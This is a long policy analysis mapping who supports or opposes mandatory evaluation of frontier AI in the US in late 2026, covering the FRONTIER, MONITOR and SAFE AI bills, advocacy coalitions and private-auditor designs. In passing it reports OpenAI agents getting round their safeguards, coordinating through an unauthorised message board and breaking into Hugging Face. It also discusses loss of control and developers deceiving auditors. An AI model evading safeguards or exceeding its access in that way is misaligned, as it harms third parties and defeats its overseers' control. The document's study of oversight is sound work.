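# Mapping who supports and who opposes AI regulation, with mandatory evaluation as the case

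## What a stakeholder map records, and what mandatory evaluation would require

A stakeholder map records who has an interest in a proposed rule, what each person or organisation wants from it, how much each cares, how much influence each has over it, and who works with whom. Ministries, aid agencies, companies and campaign groups draw up these maps before a decision, usually to find out whether a proposal can pass and, if it can't, who would have to change their mind. The proposal considered here, mandatory evaluation, would create a legal duty to submit an advanced AI model, or its developer's safety practices, to testing or audit. No US federal law imposes that duty, but by the first week of December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would.

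Stakeholder analysis grew out of political science and management. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) gave business schools the word "stakeholder" for anyone who can affect what a firm is trying to do, or whom the firm's actions affect. Health researchers adopted the idea because health reforms tend to run into doctors, insurers, ministries and manufacturers, who all have ways of stopping them. Ruairí Brugha and Zsuzsa Varvasovszky brought this work together in two papers published in *Health Policy and Planning* in 2000. One reviewed the history and uses of stakeholder analysis, and the other was a practical guide that drew on a study of alcohol policy in Hungary. Their main caution was that an analysis loses its predictive value as the situation changes, and they advised analysts to use it alongside other methods.

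### The terms, and a block of flats

Suppose the residents of a block of flats are to vote on installing a lift. The stakeholders are all those who can affect the proposal or would be affected by it: the residents, the landlord, and perhaps the firm that hopes to build the lift. A stakeholder's position is either the version of the proposal it prefers or its support for or opposition to a given version. Salience is how much a stakeholder cares about the proposal compared with its other concerns. The lift has high salience for a woman with bad knees on the fifth floor and low salience for the student below her, who will move out by summer.

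Power is the ability to change the outcome, whether through formal authority, money, information, votes or public standing. The landlord has a good deal of power because the lift can't be installed without his signature, which makes him a veto player, an actor whose consent is necessary for any change. The residents of the upper floors are a coalition if they meet, agree on a design and send one person to argue for it, because they then share a position and coordinate. If each of them privately wants a lift but none has spoken to the others, an analyst who counts them as a bloc will overestimate their power.

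Finally, political feasibility is how likely a rule is to pass and then take effect, given everyone's positions and power. A rule can pass and still fail to take effect, just as residents can vote for a lift and then refuse to pay for its maintenance.

The example also shows the most damaging mistake in maps of this sort, which is to treat positions on different proposals as positions on the same one. Everyone in the building may be "for a lift", but that agreement disappears when they are asked about a lift that the landlord pays for and then about one that adds the same monthly charge to every flat, including those on the ground floor. Analysts have formulas for turning positions, salience and power into a forecast, but no formula helps if the positions refer to different lifts.

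### Four things that "supports evaluation" can mean

AI evaluation has the same problem in a worse form, because nearly everyone in the debate can say truthfully that they support it. The phrase covers at least four rules, which differ in how much control over a model's release they take away from the company that built it:

1. Voluntary testing. A developer lets a government agency or an outside group examine its model if it chooses to. Nobody can compel the test or act on a bad result.
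2. A yearly audit of the company's practices. The law obliges the developer to bring in an outsider who checks how it manages risk. The auditor's subject is the company, and the audit follows the calendar whether or not a new model is about to come out.
3. Testing by a licensed private body. The developer must submit to an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The state now decides who may examine, and can take the licence away.
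4. Government approval before release. A model stays off the market until an agency agrees to let it out.

Evaluation becomes mandatory at the yearly audit. Someone who wants only voluntary testing opposes mandatory evaluation, even if they speak warmly of testing.

The scale leaves out at least two things that actors fight over. One is whether the examiners work for the government or for a private firm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of one governance blueprint, treats this as a separate design choice. The blueprint assumed a market of private examiners, which would have to be built from nothing. The institute observed that, with only about five companies at the frontier, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. An actor might therefore want strict approval rules with private examiners, or milder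 rules with government ones.

The other is how hard it is for the government to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarises a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had privately shared with members of Congress. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the developer and its models. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The description "supports mandatory evaluation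 and a government power to stop dangerous models" fits this draft, but it would also fit a law that let an official block a model alone, immediately and on suspicion.

A law can also provide for shutting down AI systems without requiring anyone to evaluate them. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The rule is severe, but it has no place on the scale because it requires no testing before an incident. Lieu's support for it is therefore weak evidence of where he stands on audits. His separate plan to draft a testing,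 auditing and disclosure bill is better evidence.

### What already exists

In December 2026, the arrangements that a bill would change did not have the force of statute. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing national-security worries about AI and trying to displace state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in its tone to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual capacity for cyberattack.

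In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of new models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the order calls on developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. On paper, the order provides only for voluntary testing.

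The present system may be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, remark that a legal requirement of approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. Both accounts can be true, because a company that sells to the government, or fears it, can treat an invitation as a condition. But such a condition depends on who is in the White House and on their mood, and a developer that declined would have broken no law. An actor who says the present system works could therefore be defending either a free choice or an informal licence, and the analyst needs to find out which.

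In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a second voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This resembles a yearly audit, but it is legally still a promise, and developers can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, without passing an audit. Congress has not yet created a licence that would distinguish rigorous auditors from friendly ones.

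Funding limits what mandatory evaluation can achieve. The federal body with the relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, gives CAISI's appropriation as $15 million a year and proposes $100 million, which the office calls an order of magnitude more, though it is nearer seven times. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a release gate binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release. If Congress required government approval but left the budget at $15 million, CAISI could not carry out the reviews properly, and models would either wait in long queues or be approved with little scrutiny.

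### The FRONTIER Act, twice

Two different texts share the name FRONTIER Act, and much of the confusion about who supports what comes from running them together.

The first began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. For three years, the draft would have pre-empted state laws on how companies build AI models, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. A safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors then split the package into eleven bills for different House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They filed the rules for the largest models separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans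 and three Democrats sponsored.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the count includes any later substantial modification, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training in stages. Companies in two higher tiers, which depend on how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, would have heavier duties. Frontier developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification organisations. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, independent audits would take place once a year.

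A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers, who would assess companies' practices and how the companies respond to risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development. The July text falls between the second and third steps of the scale because its examiners are licensed, but they examine a company once a year and do not clear individual models.

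Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted the licensed-verifier idea, welcomed the bill for setting one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and letting competing verifiers choose the test methods. Its praise is weak as independent evidence because the bill adopts Fathom's own proposal. Fathom also thought the bill gave the government too few tools to make a company close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent, and this criticism is more informative than its praise.

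The most contentious clause, section 9(b), concerned state authority, not testing. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or risk disclosure. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, presents this as a concession after the June draft, because states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The clause would still have kept state legislatures out of the subject that the bill regulates.

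On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a second version. That version turns section 9(b) into what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state rules but let states keep more protective ones. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally signed on to the new bill.

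### MONITOR and SAFE

The other two proposals came out in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should place truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, who had published an outline two weeks before.

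The table lists both versions of FRONTIER beside them. For the December proposals, it follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
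| When | Every year | No approval step before release | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| Whose standard | Congress's: adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standards | The evaluation regime of a new Commerce regulator | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or by emergency order |
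| State law | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

Only MONITOR reaches the fourth step of the scale in the strict sense, because it requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. SAFE instead gives the Commerce Secretary the power to block a release. If the agency is slow or short-staffed, a model stays off the market under MONITOR, but under SAFE it comes out unless officials act in time. A developer racing competitors has good reason to care more about that difference than about anything in the tests.

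Hashim and colleagues nonetheless rank SAFE as the strongest of the three, and their reasons show how much a ranking depends on its criteria. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and have them test a model before the company starts using it internally. A rule about release does not cover internal use. When AI agents from the developer OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they were running on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a release rule would not have covered it. It is less clear that SAFE's test would have caught the problem, because the breach began during an evaluation, though evaluators on the premises might have noticed it sooner.

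SAFE also covers much more than evaluation. It would let CAISI make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone could accept every test in SAFE and still oppose the bill because of these powers or the liability provision. An advocate who wants quick action could object instead that the emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, companies would face most of its duties from September 2028.

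The sponsors do not all describe the bill in the same way. In the November release from Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs mentions civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy mentions clear rules, outside scrutiny, and room for Utah to set its own safeguards, a description that would also fit a yearly audit. Because she is the only Republican on the bill, it matters whether she is committed to the whole draft or only to the parts she mentioned.

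### Which version, and when

Careless readers of a stakeholder map most often go wrong over state law. Bullock, a legal commentator, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it overrode too much state law. A map that lists him as an opponent of the Great American AI Act is correct, but a reader could wrongly infer that he opposes evaluation, which he supports. A reader could just as easily assume that a company that praised FRONTIER in July supports audits. The company may have wanted them, or it may have accepted them in exchange for relief from fifty state legislatures. The November revision keeps the verifiers but removes most of that relief, so the July endorsement is now weak evidence of the company's position.

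The bills' texts will probably change again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends at the start of January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the next Congress, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Beyer said in November that he and his colleagues were still collecting advice on SAFE's text.

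## The case for government-set tests that can stop a release

MONITOR and SAFE come close to what a coalition had asked of the Senate eleven weeks earlier. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, Republican John Thune and Democrat Chuck Schumer, setting out the minimum they would expect from a federal law on frontier AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter.

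The signatories mainly demand that the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also want compulsory, independent evaluations both before a company releases a model and before it uses the model internally, and they want states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They don't explicitly ask for a power to block a release. An enforceable standard might let an agency keep a model off the market, or only let it fine the developer afterwards. The letter is therefore strong evidence that its signatories want government standards and tests, but weaker evidence that they want the government to be able to stop a release.

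The signatories are unusually mixed. They include AI safety groups such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which campaign for consumers and children. Common Cause and Issue One, which normally work on elections and money in politics, also signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group concerned with marriage and child-rearing. No trade union signed. The individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who helped write his state's AI safety law.

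### Why the companies' own tests are not enough

The argument begins with the harm AI can do to outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company, which had no say in the decision to run them. A developer collects the gains from a risky model but bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to accept more risk than the people around it would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extends this argument to human extinction in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He likens the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette, because the companies themselves concede a good chance that it would end human life.

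Someone who takes the worst cases seriously will want a check before release, even though the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to apply that principle to companies that design AI agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

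The company also holds most of the evidence such a check would need. The signatories complain that developers have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models, and that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. OpenAI did disclose the July breach, but when Senator Hawley wanted to investigate it, he still had to ask the company for information, even with a subcommittee behind him. He sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and a deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

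Voluntary promises don't fix this, because a company can withdraw its promise and has a reason to if its rivals are racing ahead. The signatories say voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The government's side of a voluntary system is just as unstable. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In August, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four colleagues complained to the administration about unpredictable reviews and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office. A developer that dislikes regulation might still prefer a published standard to such unpredictable oversight.

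The summer's incidents made the argument urgent. OpenAI's agents got round their safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, concluded in a letter to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

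The breach is strong evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own test, but weaker evidence that a government would have done better. Government evaluators also have to provoke dangerous behaviour in a test environment, and their containment can fail too.

These arguments support having someone outside the company examine the model, but the case for a government-set standard needs a further step. An independent auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan can still pass a company whose plan is poor. This is why the September signatories put who writes the standard ahead of whether the tester is independent. The case for a power to block a release is similar. If an evaluator finds a serious danger and nobody can act on the finding, the company that wanted to release the model still makes the decision.

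### The legislators

Hawley and Blumenthal held this view before the summer's alarm. They introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September of that year. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal said companies had rushed out unsafe products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and workers. A year later he still declined to say whether AI threatens human existence, so his support for testing evidently does not depend on that belief.

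Their bill is milder than its reputation, because it could stop the release of an untested system but not of one that tested badly. A developer could not release an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme and handing over code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill contains no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model even after a terrible report.

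Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would go further. Under the framework she published in October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm that a developer met the standards before release. She argues that managing the risks requires "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Party control of the Senate is changing, so she could chair the committee from January.

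Senator Warner has a bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Its text provides for testing before public release and defines a frontier model by its ability to seriously endanger security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition addresses the danger more directly than one based on the amount of computation used in training, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing rule covers it.

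The hardest senators to place are those who spent September negotiating in private. Thune, the Commerce chairman Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a power to block certain unsafe models, which a company could challenge in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar said publicly that developers should have to work with government experts. Thune said only that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without losing the AI race, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Most other details came from aides and lobbyists, so it would be rash to map Thune or Cruz as a supporter of a release gate. The package would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some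 of the same risks, so it would have failed the September letter's minimum even with the blocking power.

Support also comes from outside the usual advocates. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### Unions and the populist right

Some groups make a similar demand but have little interest in evaluation itself. They object that a few companies are making decisions that belong to everyone.

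In May, more than 60 conservatives asked President Trump for an executive order on testing frontier models. The group Humans First organised the request, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, joined it. They wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before deployment, as quoted in SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. They wrote that no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could undermine the country's security, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*.

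The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies among the May letter's signatories. All three organisations signed the September letter. Their people had already explicitly asked for government approval in May, so the softer wording in September probably understates what those three organisations want. The same inference doesn't apply to Consumer Reports or Common Cause.

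Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, is on the opposite side of politics from Bannon's group but uses almost the same words in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*: "No company should be allowed to determine unilaterally how much risk humanity must accept" (Weingarten, 2026). She wants public standards and independent verification. She says her union already requires AI companies to make independently certified commitments before they enter classrooms. The union also works with technology companies to train teachers, so she is not calling for a boycott.

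The position of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, is less clear. Its president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous" in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). But when she described the federation's plans in Mueller's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, she talked about jobs, state legislatures and elections, and rejected a moratorium on data centres.

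*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles, is the closest thing to a union position on testing. The Future of Life Institute lists the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as supporters of the declaration. It calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, including review before development where it isn't obvious that people could control them. Support for a broad declaration is weak evidence of what a union would do about a particular bill, so an analyst should record the AFL-CIO's position on tests that can stop a release as unknown until someone asks.

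### Tests, a pause or a ban

Many people who would vote for mandatory tests want much stronger regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

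The Sanders–Casar bill makes testing the condition for ending its pause. Weingarten would likewise stop the development of potentially catastrophic systems until verified safeguards exist, and would separately prohibit AI systems from improving themselves beyond human control. Irreplaceable, a group modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, began a seven-figure campaign this December to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. The Pro-Human declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

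A test-only bill would give all of them part of what they want. The Future of Life Institute, which published the declaration, also signed the more modest minimum in the September letter. Its signature is some evidence that people who want a halt will accept tests as a first step, though some may not, because official approval might look to them like permission for the race to continue.

A ban on superintelligence would still require evaluation. The Sanders–Casar definition covers an AI "that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and a regulator would have to test a system to know whether it met that definition. Anyone who thinks the tests are too crude to govern releases should doubt the ban for the same reason.

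### Are the tests and the testers ready?

That doubt is the most serious objection to the position. The May signatories compare AI with aircraft, which need certification before they fly, but aviation regulators have decades of crashes to learn from and broadly agreed methods. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, says that AI is hard to measure and that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. She sees this as a reason to start now, though a sceptic could doubt the results on the same grounds.

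Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains the best-developed reply, which is to test first and set standards afterwards. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to recommend standards or licensing rules based on what it learned. It would update the plan every year, and the programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Freedman's point about frozen rules has little force against this design, or against Cantwell's, under which an agency writes the standards and can revise them.

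But the reply puts off deciding what score counts as a pass. It justifies requiring tests, but gives much less support to letting the government block a model because of its score. With an immature test, a government with that power could hold back a safe model, or clear a dangerous one and give its developer an official certificate to cite. Supporters of the power can fairly answer that if nobody can measure the danger well enough to justify a block, the company can't measure it well enough to promise safety either. The disagreement is then about who should bear the uncertainty, and better tests alone won't settle it.

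The staffing objection is easier to address because money would help. But CAISI is short of legal standing as well as money, since Congress has never formally authorised it, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have written CAISI into law. Cantwell would add independent experts to the government's own. The Hawley–Blumenthal text gives the Energy Department its 90-day deadline but specifies no amount of funding for the work, so the staffing objection remains.

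The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would last until the new department was fully staffed, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A shortage of inspectors would therefore hold up the companies, giving developers a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator. A president hostile to regulation would also have a reason to fill the posts quickly, perhaps with people who would approve everything.

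## The case for independent audits, and how the developers differ on it

A government that can't hire enough inspectors can license other people to inspect. The United States already does this with the accounts of listed companies. Private firms audit them, and a federally supervised board can bar an audit firm that breaks the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for doing the same with AI. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already test AI models or certify products, so they have relevant experience but might also gain business from such audits.

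### Why private auditors rather than officials

Few people can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, and developers compete to employ them. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, thinks a testing body would need a lot of money, mostly from the industry, to attract world-class staff and pay for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework*. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public wouldn't have to depend entirely on governments for that expertise. Licensing auditors would let organisations outside the civil-service pay scale hire these experts, but it wouldn't create more of them, and Congress could get part of the hiring benefit by letting a testing agency pay more.

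The argument from speed is stronger. A developer keeps changing its model and the software around it, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would return after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the parts that change daily. An agency that has to publish a draft rule and collect comments before it changes a test would struggle to keep up. This also counts against the yearly audit in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which is close to the "stale PDFs" their paper warns about.

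Publishing everything would let outsiders check a company's claims, but it would also expose trade secrets to thieves and rivals, and much of the material needs an expert to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. An AI auditor could work under similar terms, with some documents shown only to part of the team and only on the developer's premises. This is a good argument for confidential inspection, but government inspectors can keep secrets too, as they do in banks and nuclear plants.

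A private auditor might add some distance from politics. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* mentions the White House's temporary export ban on Anthropic's models. A developer that remembers the ban may prefer to open its records to a firm that cannot issue such an order.

The last argument is that a federal audit law would give the country one standard. If every state writes its own law, a developer may have to hire different auditors to check the same model against different definitions of danger. Saxena reports that Trahan's office says her bill with Obernolte would "federalise" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a federal agency with its own inspectors would also create a single standard, so this argument doesn't specifically favour private auditors. Whether to use private auditors and whether to displace state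 law are separate questions, and the developers combine their answers differently.

### From licence to sanction

Anthropic (2026) describes most of the steps of such a regime in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The duties would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, though the revenue and spending thresholds exclude small firms.

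An evaluator would first certify that it was independent of the developers, possibly by disclosing its funding, shareholdings and board seats. Anthropic would "explore" a licensing system, while the FRONTIER Act would require one. Within six months of the law's passage, every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator.

The evaluator would begin with the developer's own risk report, which the company would have to produce at least twice a year. The report would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The evaluator would see an unredacted copy, test the company's most capable models, and question the company. It would then publish a review of the report's reasoning, the redactions in the public version, and any disagreement about the level of risk.

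Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor go further from the company's script. Auditors would choose their own measures, look at training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The paper also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
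- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything material.

The paper concedes that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so for now a company could pass an honest and competent audit by deceiving the auditor. A law that requires "an independent audit" without naming a level would not prevent this.

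Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would check the reports for four kinds of violation: the developer skipped a required document or evaluation; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

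The framework also offers ways to stop the agency from overreaching. One would make it sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, as in the draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with Congress. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would give the private evaluator a great deal of power, because if an evaluator with proper credentials and full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no grounds to act, even if its own scientists disagreed.

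### Who pays the auditor

This makes the standard objection to private auditing more serious. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year. The problem could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are only about five frontier developers. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one by being strict, but an AI auditor could lose a fifth of its possible market.

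Anthropic calls the danger "evaluator shopping". It and Brundage and colleagues offer several remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem:

- Disclosure rules and cooling-off periods deal with auditors who own shares in a developer or hope for a job there. They leave the fee alone.
- A common fund breaks the direct payment, because developers pay the fund and the fund pays the auditors. But if the developer still chooses, an auditor who wants the next assignment still has to please it.
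- Random assignment takes away the choice. An agency would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and draw from the best, particularly in high-stakes cases.
- An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor work. Brundage and colleagues would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts.

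A common fund and random assignment together would answer most of the objection. But they need enough good auditors to choose from, and Anthropic admits that a mature supply doesn't exist. Its framework also requires only the certificate of independence. The fund, the ratings and the random draw are measures governments "could" adopt, and a legislator in a hurry might include only the certificate.

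Supporters of auditing can fairly reply that officials have conflicts of interest too. An inspector may hope for a job in the industry, and the head of an agency may want to please the president. This narrows the gap between government examiners and private auditors, but it doesn't remove the private auditors' conflicts.

Developers also control access to their models, which gives them influence over assessors beyond any fees they pay. They usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Even an assessor who takes no fee wants the developer to grant access again. A legal right of access, which only a legislature can create, would solve much of this.

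### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have promised more access than any law requires. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two assessments that had taken place by September.

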